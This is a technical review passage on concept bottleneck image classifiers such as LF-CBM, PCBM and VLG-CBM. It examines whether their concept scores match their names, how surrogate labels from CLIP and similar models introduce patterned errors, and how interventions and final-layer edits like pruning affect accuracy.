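A bottleneck with random concept vectors can be nearly as accurate as one with named concepts, so class accuracy doesn't show whether a "red belly" score has anything to do with red bellies. Two other tests are more direct. One is to show people the images that score highest on a concept and ask whether the name fits. The other is to compare the scores with correct concept labels, on images that have them. LF-CBM does fairly well when people judge the names, but often badly when its scores are compared with the labels.

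### Ratings from crowdworkers

Oikarinen and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate all 4,505 concept neurons in their ImageNet model. For each neuron, three workers saw the ten validation images that activated it most and rated how well the concept's name described them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). As a baseline, workers rated the names CLIP-Dissect gave to the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50 backbone.

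The mean rating was 3.91 for LF-CBM's neurons and 3.65 for the backbone's. Crowdworkers agreed or strongly agreed with the name in 76.4% of LF-CBM ratings and 65.2% of backbone ratings. With thousands of neurons, chance can't explain the difference, though 0.26 points on a five-point scale is modest. Four of the researchers also each rated 100 neurons per model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They were stricter than the crowdworkers but also rated LF-CBM's neurons higher, with a mean of 3.66 compared with 3.30 for the backbone's.

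The baseline neurons were at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them to match a name, so a low rating can mean either that the name was poor or that no name would fit the neuron.

In a second study, workers compared two explanations of the same ImageNet prediction and chose the more reasonable one. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most, leaving out negative scores and weights. Across 350 images, workers preferred LF-CBM to the ordinary ResNet-50 in 64.2% of ratings and to a ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer in 65.2%. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed every worker who had given an inconsistent answer, those shares rose to 74.4% and 78.8%.

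Workers had no clear preference between LF-CBM and its dense version, which surprised the researchers. The five listed concepts often account for 60–70% of a sparse model's decision but only a few percent of a dense model's. The workers couldn't have known this because they saw only the concepts' names, not how much each contributed. Their answers measure whether an explanation sounds plausible for the picture, which it can even if it leaves out most of what the model used. The study also included only images that all four models classified correctly, although wrong concept scores are one of the four causes of error that Oikarinen and colleagues identify in their model.

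### What the top ten images can miss

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so ten of them are 0.02% of the set. Suppose 1,000 of the images show stripes. A "stripes" neuron ranks ten of these above everything else and scores the other 990 no differently from images without stripes. Workers would give it a 5. Its AUC, the probability that a striped image outscores one without stripes, would be

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 990 \times 0.5}{1000} = 0.505$$

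which is barely better than guessing. The final layer uses the neuron's score on every image, so for nearly all of them the name would be wrong.

Workers who see only a neuron's top ten images also can't tell whether it detects a concept or a class that has that concept. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so a single class can fill the top ten. If a neuron named "red belly" actually detects one species of red-bellied bird, every picture the workers see will contain a red belly. To find the mistake, they would need pictures of other red-bellied birds, or of the same species with its belly hidden.

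### A definition of faithfulness

In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues published a way to test the concept layer separately from the classifier. They call a concept layer faithful if its weights minimise the expected concept error on the task's own images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\Big[L\big(W_c\,h(x),\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here c is the list of true concept labels for image x, L is a loss for wrong concept scores, and P_task is the distribution of images and true concepts that the classifier will be used on. The formula doesn't include the class, so a faithful layer can still leak information about the class, and a classifier can be accurate even if the layer is unfaithful.

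This definition of faithfulness is relative to the backbone, so a layer with the best possible weights counts as faithful even if the embedding doesn't encode the concept. But someone reading an explanation needs the scores to be correct, so it matters that the experiments also report concept accuracy.

Post-hoc methods can't minimise this error directly because they have no true concept labels for the task's images. PCBM with example images uses other images that have correct labels, while LF-CBM and VLG-CBM use another model to label the task's images. Either substitution can make the concept layer unfaithful.

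### Concept images unlike the task's images

PCBM may learn "striped" from photographs of tigers and then apply the vector to pictures of shirts. Even if "striped" means the same thing in both, the embeddings may differ enough for the vector to fail. To estimate the risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}}$$

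The first term on the right is the error on the auxiliary concept images, d measures how different the two sets of images are, and Ω allows for the limited number of images. The last term is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can achieve on both sets.

To estimate d, they train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their embeddings. If it misclassifies a fraction ε of test images, d is about 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, so d is 0. With ε = 0.05, d is 1.8 and contributes 0.9 to the bound. The error on a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

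The estimate is more useful for comparing sets of concept images, and it needs no concept labels for the task. The correlation between d and the actual gap in concept error was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden.

The test with CUB and Broden is harsher than PCBM's normal use, where the positive and negative examples both come from the concept bank. When the concept images came from Broden, Schmalwasser and colleagues took only the positive examples from there and drew the negative ones from CUB. A classifier can separate those two groups by recognising which dataset an image belongs to, without learning the concept.

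They also treat λ_ideal as negligible because a concept means the same thing in both sets. That doesn't quite follow for a linear layer, because the embedding may have no single direction that corresponds to "striped" for both tigers and shirts, even if a person uses the word in the same sense for both.

### Surrogate errors that follow a pattern

Errors in surrogate labels do the most damage when they depend on something the backbone can detect. Suppose the true label for one concept is c\*, the surrogate label is c̃, and the trained layer's prediction is ĉ. For common losses such as cross-entropy, training on the surrogate labels ends when, for every feature h_j of the embedding,

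$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\,h_j\big] = 0$$

The layer would also be optimal for the true labels if the same equation held with c\* in place of c̃. The difference ĉ − c\* equals (ĉ − c̃) + (c̃ − c\*), and training has already brought the first part's average to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c^*)\,h_j\big]$$

This is zero if the surrogate labels are all correct, or if their errors are unrelated to every feature. The derivation covers VLG-CBM, which trains its concept layer with cross-entropy. LF-CBM's cosine-cubed loss is outside the family of losses the derivation assumes, so the result is suggestive for LF-CBM but not proven.

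For example, take four pictures: a boat on a lake, an empty lake, a street and a forest. One feature is 1 when there is water and −1 when there isn't. If CLIP detects a boat wherever there is water, its only error is +1 on the empty lake. The average of error times feature is then 0.25, and training makes the "boat" score respond to water. If CLIP had also wrongly detected a boat on the street, the two errors times this feature would be +1 and −1, and the average would be 0.

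Random errors do much less harm. If someone flips 25% of the labels at random, images with a boat have an average label of 0.75 and images without one have an average of 0.25. The gap between the averages has halved, but the average label still depends only on whether the image has a boat. A linear layer trained on enough images learns the same direction as before, with a smaller range of scores.

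Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this by arguing that random errors are uncorrelated with the features and cancel out. Flipped labels do introduce some correlation, because the errors are negative where the concept is present and positive where it is absent. This correlation rescales the scores without changing which images score higher.

### The Elements experiments

LF-CBM learned concepts far better from correct labels than from CLIP's on Elements, a dataset of synthetic shapes. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The backbone was a small five-layer network trained on pictures each containing several objects, and the bottleneck had to classify pictures of a single object into 36 classes.

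Schmalwasser and colleagues trained PCBM's concept vectors on four sets of images, always with correct labels. One set came from the task itself. Two had several objects per image, with either all of them or at least one showing the concept. The last had abstract patterns that looked quite different from the task's images. They trained LF-CBM and VLG-CBM on the task's images with surrogate labels.

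The experiment also replaced the learned final layer with an oracle, a fixed rule that maps true concepts to classes, such as red, striped and square to the class for red striped squares. A learned final layer can compensate for wrong names. If a concept layer swapped the "red" and "blue" scores, the learned layer would put a positive weight on "blue" for the red square and classify it correctly. The oracle would misclassify every red or blue object.

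| Method | Source of concept training | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PCBM | Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| PCBM | Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| PCBM | Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
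| LF-CBM | Correct labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| LF-CBM | DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned final layers score 99–100% in every case, so class accuracy alone would not reveal a problem. With the oracle, PCBM trained on abstract patterns drops to 21%, even though its concept vectors were 98% accurate on the patterns themselves. LF-CBM with CLIP drops to 54%, and VLG-CBM drops to 4%, little better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. The model with random label noise still scores 98%, as expected from the argument about random errors.

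Concept accuracy and oracle accuracy sometimes differ sharply. In the second row, PCBM gets only 70% of concepts right, but its oracle accuracy is 99%. Its concept vectors closely match the reference vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the problem is probably the cut-off. A single object may score too low to pass a cut-off learned from pictures full of objects, but the right concepts still score highest.

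VLG-CBM shows the opposite pattern, getting 85% of concepts right but almost no classes. Concept accuracy is easy to inflate because most concepts are absent from any one picture. If the 36 classes came from four shapes, three colours and three textures, a layer that marked every concept absent would be right 70% of the time but useless for classification. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO struggled to detect these concepts, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

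Comparing the directions of concept vectors works less well across methods. The LF-CBM model with random noise has 98% concept accuracy, but its vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the reference vectors, so very different directions can evidently separate the same images.

They also measured how strongly each labeller's errors correlated with the backbone's features. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO. But these values are nearly equal, and the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst with the oracle. The correlation can show that errors follow a pattern, but it doesn't seem precise enough for choosing a labeller.

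### How far the Elements results carry over

CLIP and Grounding DINO learned mostly from ordinary pictures, which look very different from flat shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's errors to this difference. The 54% and 4% may therefore not hold for photographs of birds or kitchens.

That doesn't explain PCBM's fall to 21%, since its labels were correct and its backbone had learned from similar objects. The fall does depend on how much the abstract patterns differ from the task's images, and the researchers chose patterns that were very different. Whether Broden's photographs differ as much from CIFAR's depends on the backbone. The concept layer also took its input from the third layer of a small network, whereas most post-hoc bottlenecks use the last embedding of a much larger one.

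A learned final layer can hide wrong concept scores regardless of the images used. There is also some evidence that patterned errors occur on photographs. When the researchers compared surrogate labels for 50 of CUB's concepts with the human annotations, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the backbone's features. Random label flips produced about as many significant correlations as expected by chance.

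### CLIP's scores on photographs with and without a concept

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* tests CLIP on photographs where people have marked the visible parts. One dataset, MonumAI, contains photographs of monuments, with concepts such as arches and columns. The researchers chose pairs of classes and a concept that belongs to only one class in each pair. They compared CLIP's average score for the concept on three groups of images: the class that has the concept, with it visible; the same class, without it visible; and the other class.

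| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept had the higher average score. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP's failure rate on CUB means it could not tell whether a feature such as a bird's tail was in view. On ImageNet, hiding the concept lowered the score by 0.17 points, while changing the class lowered it by more than 4.

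These scores can still help with classification, because they distinguish birds that typically have a feature from birds that don't. One could defend them as descriptions of the typical class member, but LF-CBM uses them to explain a single photograph, which may not show the feature.

### Surrogate labels against human labels

Other tests measure how well the whole set of labels matches human annotation. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues gave every method the dataset's own concept list, so that poor names from a language model couldn't cause any failure. They compared labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small language model that accepts images, with human labels on CUB and CelebA. For the artificial scenes in Shapes3d, they compared the models' labels with the known colours, sizes and shapes. The table gives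 precision, then recall.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

No labeller is good on all three datasets. LLaVA-Phi3 does about as well as guessing on Shapes3d, though the concepts there are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the scenes causes this, which fits the Elements results. Even on CelebA's natural photographs, the best labeller reaches only 0.69 and 0.67.

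The high figures on CUB should be read with some caution. The prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 included the class name, so the model could answer a question about a crow's wings from its training on crows rather than from the image. Because CUB's labels are set per species, that answer would usually be scored as correct. Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 is also far above the 0.72 that Srivastava and colleagues measured. If VLG-CBM's class lists here came from CUB's own species attributes, nearly every detection would match the labels by construction.

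CLIP's scores, however, aren't yes-or-no labels, so Debole and colleagues helped it by training a small classifier for each concept to convert the scores into labels. Larger models might do better than any of the three, but the researchers left them out because they make labelling much more expensive.

### Correct classes from incorrect concepts

*Concepts Worth Having*, the follow-up by Debole and colleagues, reports how well the finished bottlenecks' concept scores match the human labels. In each cell below, the first number is the AUC averaged over concepts, and the second is the F1 score for the class. The class is whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3d, the celebrity's gender in CelebA, the species in CUB, and whether the lesion is malignant in the skin lesion data.

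| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.91, 0.68 |
| LaBo | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.98 | 0.66, 0.27 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| LF-CBM | 0.72, 0.96 | 0.68, 0.99 | 0.45, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68, 0.49 | 0.62, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.43 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.82, 0.98 | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.67 |

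On CelebA, LF-CBM predicts gender better than the model trained on human concept labels, but its concept scores are much worse. On CUB, it identifies species about as well as the original bottleneck, yet its concept AUC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. As in the Elements result, but here on real photographs, the final layer can identify the right species from concept scores that don't match their names.

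The re-run may not exactly replicate LF-CBM. An appendix to the 2025 study lists cross-entropy as the loss for its concept layer, where the original uses cosine cubed. The re-run also used CUB's own concept list, which includes phrases such as "buff upper-tail" that CLIP may match poorly. LF-CBM's similarity filter would normally delete some of the neurons for such phrases. The 0.45 result is therefore strong evidence against trusting an unfiltered neuron because of its name, but weaker evidence about LF-CBM as Oikarinen and colleagues run it.

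VH-CBM also uses CLIP's image embeddings, but its few human labels raise the AUC on CUB to 0.92, compared with 0.66 for LaBo. The main problem is therefore probably how CLIP matches images to phrases.

### Information in the wrong concepts

Debole and colleagues also tested whether concept scores reveal more about the class than the true concepts do. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted scores. If F_pred and F_true are the two classifiers' F1 scores, the leakage over k concepts is

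$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_{\text{pred}}(\ell) - F_{\text{true}}(\ell),\; 0\big)$$

where Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1. In the published version, which appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, Debole and colleagues add that a single lucky mistake doesn't count as leakage. The mistakes have to help systematically across the dataset.

On CelebA, the leakage was 0.92 for VLG-CBM, 0.53 for LF-CBM and 0.42 for LaBo. The scores named after the concepts least related to gender still contained a lot of information about it. Human labels didn't prevent this, since the original bottleneck had a leakage of 0.41.

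On CUB, all three models scored 0.02 or less, including LF-CBM, whose concept AUC was 0.45. These low values aren't reassuring, because the measure stays near zero even when the predicted concept scores are wrong. CUB's true labels are set by species, so a classifier given enough of them can identify the bird almost perfectly, and predicted scores can hardly do better.

### Attempts to repair CLIP's scores

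*Enhancing Concept Localization* proposes a correction called CHILI, which works on the transformer version of CLIP's image encoder. Such an encoder divides the image into patches and combines information from them through many units called attention heads. CLIP's score for a phrase is then, apart from a remainder ε, a sum of contributions:

$$S = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{l,h,i} + \varepsilon$$

where l is the layer, h the attention head and i the patch. CHILI separates the contributions that come from the object itself from those that come from its surroundings, and keeps only the first kind. A "tail" score should then depend on the patches that show a tail. The researchers report that bottlenecks built this way lose only a little accuracy.

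*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that its method, CSS, produces concept scores closer to the human labels on CUB's test images than CLIP's own scores are. Of its three measures, only the distance to those labels tests whether the scores match the named concepts. The other two favour scores that vary little within a species and differ strongly between species, so a concept layer that recognised the species but not the concepts would do very well on both.

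## Correcting concept scores and editing the final layer

When a concept bottleneck misclassifies a photograph, a concept score or a weight in the final layer may be wrong. A person can replace a wrong score and recompute the class for that one image, which is called an intervention. Correcting a weight changes the model, since each weight affects every image. Oikarinen and colleagues found both kinds of error in LF-CBM's ImageNet model. They also found errors that neither correction fixes, either because the photograph's class label is wrong or ambiguous, or because no concept in the set describes the difference between two classes, such as the barn spider and the European garden spider.

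### Corrections in the original models

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with those recorded in the dataset. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so one doctor working with the model might do better than either alone. Showing this would require a study with real doctors.

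Corrections slightly raised the error of one model, a joint model with λ = 0.01. This setting put too little weight on the concept loss, so the model's scores matched the true concepts poorly and its final layer learned to use other information in them. The independent bottleneck's final layer had trained on true concept values, so that model was slightly worse than the others without corrections and better than them with all ten concepts corrected.

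A linear final layer also benefited less from corrections than a small three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The difference matters for post-hoc bottlenecks because most have linear final layers.

On CUB, the final layers of the sequential and joint models take raw scores, so Koh and colleagues couldn't enter a correction as a plain "yes" or "no". They used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the photograph showed that part of the bird. After several groups of corrections, accuracy improved substantially for the independent and sequential models, but not for the joint model. Corrections did improve a joint model that passed probabilities to its final layer,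 but without them it was less accurate than the joint model that passed raw scores.

These simulated experts never make mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* tests imperfect corrections on a synthetic task about robots. In one setting, a concept bottleneck scored 84.5% without corrections and 91.8% when at most one uncertain concept per robot was corrected perfectly. With expert corrections it scored 88.6%, and with a language model's corrections it scored 83.9%. When the expert corrected every uncertain concept, the score was lower, at 86.0%.

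### What number to insert in a post-hoc bottleneck

A PCBM score has no upper or lower limit, and its scale depends on the length of the concept vector. A user who knows that an image has stripes therefore still doesn't know whether to set the stripes score to 0.4 or 12. One option is to use the average score of the 50 example images that show stripes, but those images usually come from another dataset.

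Percentiles work only for fairly common concepts. If 10% of photographs show a concept and the scores rank them correctly, the 95th percentile falls in the middle of that group. If only 1% show it, the 95th percentile is the score of a photograph without the concept. Many of LF-CBM's 4,505 ImageNet concepts, such as "a diving tank", are probably that rare.

LF-CBM's standardised scores make it easier to remove a concept than to add one. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the model classified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, partly because "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting the score to 0 changed the prediction to strainer. A score of 0 is the average over the training images, and it removes the concept's contribution to every class. Few ImageNet photographs show hats, so 0 is a reasonable value for "no hat", but there is no equally natural value for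 "there is a hat".

Leakage makes it even harder to choose a corrected score. If "red belly" scores 3 for cardinals and 2 for scarlet tanagers, a user who inserts either number to correct a missed red belly also gives the final layer evidence about the species. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the concept's true value doesn't determine what the score should be.

The user also has to find the wrong score. *Chat-CBM* (2025) argues that label-free models are hard to correct because they have so many concepts and CLIP's scores are dense and noisy. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) leaves LF-CBM out of its intervention tests because the original paper has "limited discussion" of them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead swaps concept scores at random and checks that accuracy falls. A drop confirms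 that the final layer uses the scores, but a model with meaningless concepts would also pass this test.

### When correct values lower accuracy

Correcting a concept score helps only if the final layer uses that score as a measure of the concept it is named for. Debole and colleagues found that concepts learned from vision-language models are often inaccurate. On the robot task in *Measuring What Matters*, corrections improved the accuracy of most models that used the task's true concepts, but could reduce accuracy when an automated method supplied the concepts.

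Corrections can also fail when the bottleneck was trained on accurate concepts. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) trained post-hoc bottlenecks on correct concept labels and then corrected the concept scores of individual images. Corrections worked well on AwA2's animal photographs and on synthetic data where the concepts fully determined the class. When the synthetic concepts explained only part of the class, corrections reduced accuracy, and adding a residual branch didn't help. On chest x-rays, corrections helped slightly, had no effect, or did harm. Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage. If the scores carried information that the concept set lacked, replacing them with the true values would remove it.

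Their alternative is to edit the embedding. They train a probe q to predict concepts from the embedding z, using a small set of labelled images. Given the corrected concepts c′, they look for a new embedding z′ that minimises

$$\lambda\,L_C\big(q(z'),\,c'\big) + d(z,\,z')$$

where d is the distance between the old and new embeddings. The first term makes the probe agree with the correction, and the second keeps the change small. For example, suppose a linear probe scores "red belly" by adding an embedding's two entries, and the user wants to lower the score of (2, 1) from 3 to 0. The nearest embedding with a score of 0 is (0.5, −0.5). The original classifier then continues from the edited embedding, so it needs no bottleneck at all.

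Ordinary chest x-ray classifiers didn't respond to such edits at first. Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned the later layers to predict the right class after a correction, and corrections became more effective than in a jointly trained bottleneck. In a synthetic test, the method still worked with 0.5% of the original labelled validation set.

### Letting one correction update other concepts

If a model misses a cardinal's red belly, it has probably missed the red breast too. In an ordinary bottleneck, the user has to correct both. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds a small module that learns how concepts vary together. "Post-hoc" has a different meaning here because the method starts from a finished bottleneck trained on human concept labels, and training the module requires those labels again.

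The model treats the concept scores as a joint normal distribution. The existing concept layer supplies the mean μ, the new module supplies the covariance matrix Σ, and everything else stays frozen. If the user corrects the concepts in set S to the scores s′, the expected scores of the remaining concepts R become

$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(s'_S - \mu_S)$$

When a single concept is corrected, Marcou and colleagues' Res-SCBM uses this rule to update its residual. Suppose "red belly" has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with "red breast". Raising "red belly" from −1 to 3 raises "red breast" by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If "red breast" started at −0.5, it moves to 2.7, and its probability rises from 38% to 94%.

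Hoffmann and colleagues tested the module on CUB, always correcting the most uncertain concept next. The area under the curve summarises class accuracy as the number of corrections grows, and its maximum is 1.

| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 2.0 hours |
| Stochastic bottleneck trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 2.3 hours |
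| Module added to the ordinary bottleneck | 68.4% | 0.968 | 12 minutes |
| Module trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 3.9 hours |

The 12-minute version gets most of the benefit, but it lags behind the stochastic model trained from scratch over the first few corrections, and a real user would probably make only a few. The version trained with simulated corrections overtakes that model on class accuracy after about 20 corrections. Its results also depend on the value inserted for a correction. During training, "yes" and "no" meant probabilities close to 1 and 0, and using Koh and colleagues' percentiles instead lowers the area to 0.904.

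CUB is a favourable test because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so each correction also narrows down the species. LF-CBM has no human concept labels to learn the covariances from. A module trained on CLIP's scores instead would learn which concepts CLIP confuses as well as which ones occur together.

### Pruning a concept from a class

Interventions must be repeated for every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead edit PCBM's final layer once. Suppose every training photograph of a table also shows a dog. The model may give "dog" a positive weight for "table" and then fail to recognise tables without dogs. Pruning sets that weight to zero and leaves the other classes' weights unchanged.

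Pruning a large weight can put the class at a disadvantage against the others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore rescale the class's remaining positive weights so that their total is the same as before:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_K\rVert_1}\right)$$

Here P is the set of pruned weights, K is the set of kept weights, and the double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The example in the table uses an invented photograph that shows a table but no dog.

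| Concept | Score | Original weight | After pruning | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Chair | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Class score for "table" | | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

If "bed" scores 2 on this photograph, pruning alone isn't enough to change the answer, but pruning and rescaling is.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these edits on ten distribution shifts built from MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else is in them. In one shift, tables appeared with dogs in the training images and with cats in the test images. The edits used no images from either domain, while fine-tuning used images from the test domain.

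| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

For PCBM, the edit achieves nearly half the gain from fine-tuning, but results differ widely between shifts. When the animal pictured with cars changed from cats to dogs, the edit raised accuracy on cars from 62% to 84%, which matched fine-tuning. When the animal pictured with beds changed from dogs to cats, accuracy on beds was 76% after the edit and 92% after fine-tuning.

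About two thirds of the average gain comes from rescaling, which doesn't target the dog but raises the table's score on any image with wood, chairs or plates. The accuracies appear to cover only photographs of the affected class, so any edit that favours that class would look good. Pruning an unrelated concept and rescaling in the same way would have been a useful control.

PCBM-h gains less, probably because its residual branch, which is trained after the concept weights, reads the whole embedding. Pruning removes "dog" from the concept part, but the embedding still encodes whether the image contains a dog. If the branch learned to associate dogs with tables, it still raises the table score when a dog is present.

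### Edits by thirty people

In practice, nobody tells the user which concept is misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and gave each nine models, this time with CLIP concepts. For each model, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They didn't know the hidden correlation or the model's accuracy. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

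| Edit to PCBM | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random pruning, same number of concepts | 60.4% |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% |
| Greedy pruning guided by test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the target domain | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 participants improved accuracy on average over the nine models, and eight improved every model. Comparison with the random baseline shows that their choices mattered. Accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Accuracy over all five classes rose by an average of 1.9 points across the nine models, about what would result if one class gained 9.9 points and the other four stayed the same.

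PCBM-h gained 9.4 points in this study, from 64.2% to 73.6%, almost as much as PCBM. Its residual branch should have kept the misleading information here too, so the larger gap between the two models' gains in the first experiment may be partly due to chance or the concept set.

The study's task was easier than it would be in practice because the instructions named the class that needed attention. Someone with a 1,000-class model would have to find that class first.

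### When removing a concept makes things worse

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* reports a much less encouraging result for PCBM. Six users marked concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, and the researchers removed those concepts for every class. Accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, fell from 25.8% to 13.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 73.9% on MetaShift, with large differences between sessions.

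The researchers suggest that these PCBMs, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, relied on the background and made little use of the birds' own features, so removing the background concepts left too little information to classify the birds. The researchers also did not rescale the remaining weights after removing concepts. Refitting the final layer on the same biased photographs raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 33.2%, and the model used new background concepts such as "bamboo".

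Their method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to reweight the training photographs. It compares the real pairings of background scores and classes with a version in which the classes are shuffled. If η is the estimated probability that a photograph's pairing came from the shuffled version, its weight is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird in a forest might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. The final layer then learns mostly from birds on unusual backgrounds. Reweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy to 55.6% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on MetaShift. The full method, which also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images, reached 51.9% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on MetaShift. Unlike pruning, both versions need the original training data.

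### Changing two weights in LF-CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues make smaller edits. They look for a misclassified image whose label and main concept scores seem correct, which suggests that the error comes from the final layer's weights. Then they choose a concept that is prominent in the image, matters for the true class and is less relevant to the predicted one. In one case, the model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket. They chose the concept "made of rope or string" because hampers are more often woven.

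The edit adds Δw to the concept's weight for the true class and subtracts Δw from its weight for the predicted class. Let s be the concept's score on this image and Δa the predicted class's lead over the true class. The true class gains sΔw and the predicted class loses sΔw, so the true class's new lead is

$$b = 2s\,\Delta w - \Delta a$$

Solving for the change in weight gives

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2s}$$

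The user chooses the lead b, typically between 0.2 and 2. Suppose "shopping basket" scores 9.0, "hamper" scores 8.2 and the rope concept scores 4. With b = 0.4, Δw is (0.8 + 0.4)/8 = 0.15, which raises "hamper" to 8.8 and lowers "shopping basket" to 8.4. The formula compares only these two classes, so if a third class scored 8.9, the model would predict that class instead.

The same edit applies to every other image. With Δw at 0.15, it moves the balance between the two classes by 0.3 times the rope score. An image of a shopping basket with rope handles and a rope score of 3 moves 0.9 towards "hamper", so the model will now misclassify it if "shopping basket" led by less than 0.9. A concept with a high score on the chosen image and low scores elsewhere is best, because it needs only a small Δw and affects few other images.

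### Can the validation set judge the edits?

Five such edits changed ten of the 4.5 million weights and raised ImageNet validation accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They fixed 38 predictions and broke 17, a net gain of 21 out of 50,000. The ten edited classes have 500 validation images, so Oikarinen and colleagues report this as a 4.2% gain on those images. That calculation assumes all the changed predictions were for images from those classes, but a higher weight for "hamper" can also cause the model to misclassify photographs from the other 990 classes as hampers.

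The paper recommends checking each edit on validation data before using it, which is sensible. However, it describes its five edits as the "beneficial" ones from a quick exploration, and it reports the gain on validation images too. If the edits were kept because they helped on those images, the same images will overstate the benefit. The paper doesn't say how many edits were rejected.

The five edits changed 55 outcomes, or 11 each. To estimate this effect roughly, suppose an edit is useless, so each of its 11 changes is equally likely to fix or break a prediction. Half of such edits would still fix more predictions than they broke, by an average of 2.7. Five useless edits selected this way would therefore show a net gain of about 14, compared with the 21 observed.

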